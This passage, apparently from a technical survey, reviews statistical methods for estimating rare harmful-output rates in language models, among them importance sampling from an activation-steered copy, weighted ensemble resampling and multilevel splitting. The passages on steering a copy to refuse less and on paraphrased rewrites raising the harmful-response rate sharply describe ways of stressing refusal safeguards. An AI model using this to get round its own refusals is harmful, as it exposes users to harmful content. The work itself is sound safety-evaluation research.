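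The two kinds of weight serve different purposes, and combining them carelessly can change the quantity being estimated. Zhang, Janson and Murphy's 2021 method steadies the variance by using the square root of the importance ratio. This is harmless when the quantity of interest is the same under any mix of prompts, as a single style's failure rate is, but the ordinary-use rate depends on the mix. In the example above, square-root weights would treat the family as 3.1 percent of ordinary use instead of 0.1 percent, and the estimate would be 0.92 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

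*Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2026) therefore keeps the full importance ratio, which fixes the estimand, and adds a separate history-based weight for the variance. The method works even if the search never settles on a rule, but it requires every option's probability to stay at or above a fixed minimum. To reduce noise, it also uses a model to predict the outcome for every option, so the importance-weighted verdicts only have to correct the model's errors. In tests on partly simulated data from an osteoarthritis study, the method kept the rate of false findings at its intended level, while existing methods had too little coverage when their outcome model was wrong.

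When prompts fall into families, an alternative method doesn't need the sampling probabilities but gives a wider interval. If the search always draws at random within a family, that family's verdicts are independent draws, and the search only affects how many there are. Bibaut and Kallus point out that this makes adaptive choice equivalent to adaptive stopping, which a confidence sequence already allows for. The evaluator can divide the error allowance among the families, compute a confidence sequence for each, multiply each bound by the family's share of ordinary use, and add up the results.

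### Random responses and random prompts

When failures are as rare as one in a million, even a large sample of ordinary prompts will usually contain none. Several recent methods estimate such probabilities from far fewer samples, but they differ in what they treat as random. Some fix the prompt x and estimate f(x), the probability that the target's randomly sampled response is harmful. Others draw the prompt at random and make the target always give its most likely output, so f(x) is either 0 or 1. The ordinary-use rate averages over both random prompts and random responses.

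Measuring f(x), the failure rate on prompt x, very precisely can't make up for a poor sample of prompts. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 10,000 fails half the time and all the rest fail once in 10 million attempts. The failure rate in ordinary use is then about 5 in 100,000. An evaluator who draws 500 prompts and measures f(x) perfectly for each has a 95 percent chance of drawing none of the prompts that fail half the time, and would then report a rate about 500 times too low.

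Two papers from 2026 treat the response as random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling with an altered copy of the target. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) resamples unfinished responses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) treats the prompt as random, as Wu and Hilton did in 2024.

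| Work | What is random | Models tested | Probabilities in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, 2024 | Prompt | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Angell and colleagues, April 2026 | Response | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B, Phi-4 | Down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| Parulekar and Liu, July 2026 | Prompt | The same three as Wu and Hilton | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
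| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | Response | TinyStories-33M, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | About 10⁻⁵ on TinyStories, 0.0025 to 0.04 on Llama |

In their main experiments, all four papers compare point estimates with the results of much larger plain samples, and none tests the coverage of confidence intervals.

### Sampling from an altered copy

Angell and colleagues first showed that checking a single response per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random responses per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

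To measure such small probabilities with less computation, they made a copy of the target and shifted its internal activations as it wrote, so that it refused less often. They sampled responses from the copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy produced only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the target does, every weight would equal the probability they wanted, and one sample would be enough. The closer a real copy comes to this, the fewer samples they need.

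A copy that is too different from the target produces many harmful responses that the target would almost never write, and their weights are close to zero. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the target's, and switch to the target alone after a set number of tokens. This also limits the weights, which cannot exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with an equal blend and a switch after ten tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the shift, the blend and the switching point.

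With 500 samples per request, the method can estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. At that probability, the same number of plain samples would find nothing 95 percent of the time. The method's estimates match those from 10,000 plain samples but use 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The comparison is weaker for the rarest failures. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an exact 95 percent interval from about 0.000003 to 0.00056, so almost any small estimate would agree with it. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful response. A request with a true rate of 2 in 100,000 has only an 18 percent chance of staying in the comparison, and if it stays, its measured rate is at least five times too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low to check with 10,000 plain samples.

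Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the copy produces the target's main kind of harmful response only once in 10,000 samples, 500 samples will miss it 95 percent of the time. The estimate will then be too low, and an interval based on the observed weights will be too narrow, for the same reason as in the 0.1 percent family example.

In the same study, the result depended heavily on wording. Another language model rewrote each of 309 requests in 25 harmless-looking ways that kept the meaning. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in 10 million for the original and 28 percent for the worst rewrite. The highest of 25 estimates will be somewhat exaggerated, but plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. When sampled 100 times on each prompt for a subset of 100 requests, this model gave at least one harmful response to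 11 percent of the originals and 61 percent of the worst rewrites.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the risk from new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30 percent of the rewrites and predicted the risk from the rest well. But they split the rewrites at random, so almost every "new" prompt had closely related prompts in the first group. Predicting the risk from real users' prompts would be harder.

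### Resampling unfinished responses

Weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists developed to simulate molecules, leaves the target unchanged. The program starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a failure. At each pause, it copies some responses and drops others so that each group has about the same number, then divides each group's total weight equally among the responses now in it.

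Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and 5 of them look worrying. After resampling, 50 worrying responses share a weight of 0.05, or 0.001 each, and 50 harmless-looking ones share 0.95. If 10 of the worrying responses and none of the others end in a failure, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001 = 1 percent. Grouping the responses badly adds noise to the estimate but no bias, because each response's expected total weight stays the same.

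Liu and colleagues group unfinished responses first by the target's internal activations, then by a judge's score. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Each run used 14,336 samples. Plain sampling needed 2.16 times as many samples as the best version for the same precision, but grouping by the judge's score alone was worse than plain sampling.

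The results still varied widely between runs. For the best version, the standard deviation was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the average estimate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so a normal interval from one run would extend well below zero. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of Angell and colleagues' method on this task. We calculate from its reported spread that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling. The gain in efficiency from an altered copy therefore depends heavily on how well the copy suits the task.

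On Llama 3.1 8B, they used 1,024 samples per run and failures that were much more common. For two prompts with failure rates of about 3 and 4 percent, the spread between five runs was no smaller than plain sampling would have given. For a prompt with a rate of 0.25 percent, the spread was less than half that of plain sampling. Like most rare-event methods, weighted ensembles seem to help only when failures are rare.

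The versions that use internal activations have the clearest advantage when the definition of a failure changes after the run. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the old samples. The estimates from these versions were off by 1 to 2 percent, while the estimate from the altered copy was 58 percent too low. The copy had been tuned to produce failures under the old definition and rarely produced the newly included ones.

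Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate is close to normal when the number of responses is large, and they give a formula for its variance. An evaluator could use these results to build a confidence interval, but the wide spread between runs suggests that the normal approximation would be poor at these sample sizes.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Wu and Hilton gave each of their methods 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events they studied. They obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Their two importance-sampling methods did best. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activations into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so n inputs give n² artificial examples. It doesn't search for inputs, and it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

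They defend such methods with the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No search could find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

Parulekar and Liu's multilevel splitting also works with activations instead of prompts. The method expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. If half of the activations at each level pass the next of 30 successively harder thresholds, the final probability is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. The thresholds measure how close an activation comes to producing the rare token. At each level, the program drops the activations that fall short, copies the others, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold.

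At a probability of 10⁻⁹, plain sampling needs about a billion inputs to produce one case. Splitting avoids the need for so many inputs, but it takes more computation than quadratic logit decomposition. Its estimates are unbiased only for a simplified distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real prompt.

Comparing such methods requires a way to score estimates that differ by factors of thousands. Squared error barely distinguishes 10⁻⁹ from zero, and measures based on logarithms are infinite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability τ and an estimate τ̂, Parulekar and Liu use

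loss = ∫ (t − τ)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = τ to t = τ̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. Rescaling the loss makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The exponent a sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With a = 1.5, an estimate that is ten times too low gets the same penalty as one that is ten times too high. With a = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times that for the high one. For any a, reporting an honest estimate minimizes the expected loss.

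The ranking depends on a. With a = 1.5, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of the three models and tied on the third. With a = 2, quadratic logit decomposition won, because it tends to overestimate.

Scoring also affects how well importance sampling appears to work. Before comparing methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment turned estimates of zero into small positive numbers. A real evaluator can't make it because they don't know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and found that both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest events, because they never found an input that produced the event.

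Even the reference values are uncertain at probabilities this low. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50 percent. The test inputs are also strings of independently drawn tokens, and the event is a single output token, so the tests differ greatly from a user asking a question and getting a harmful answer. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behavior.
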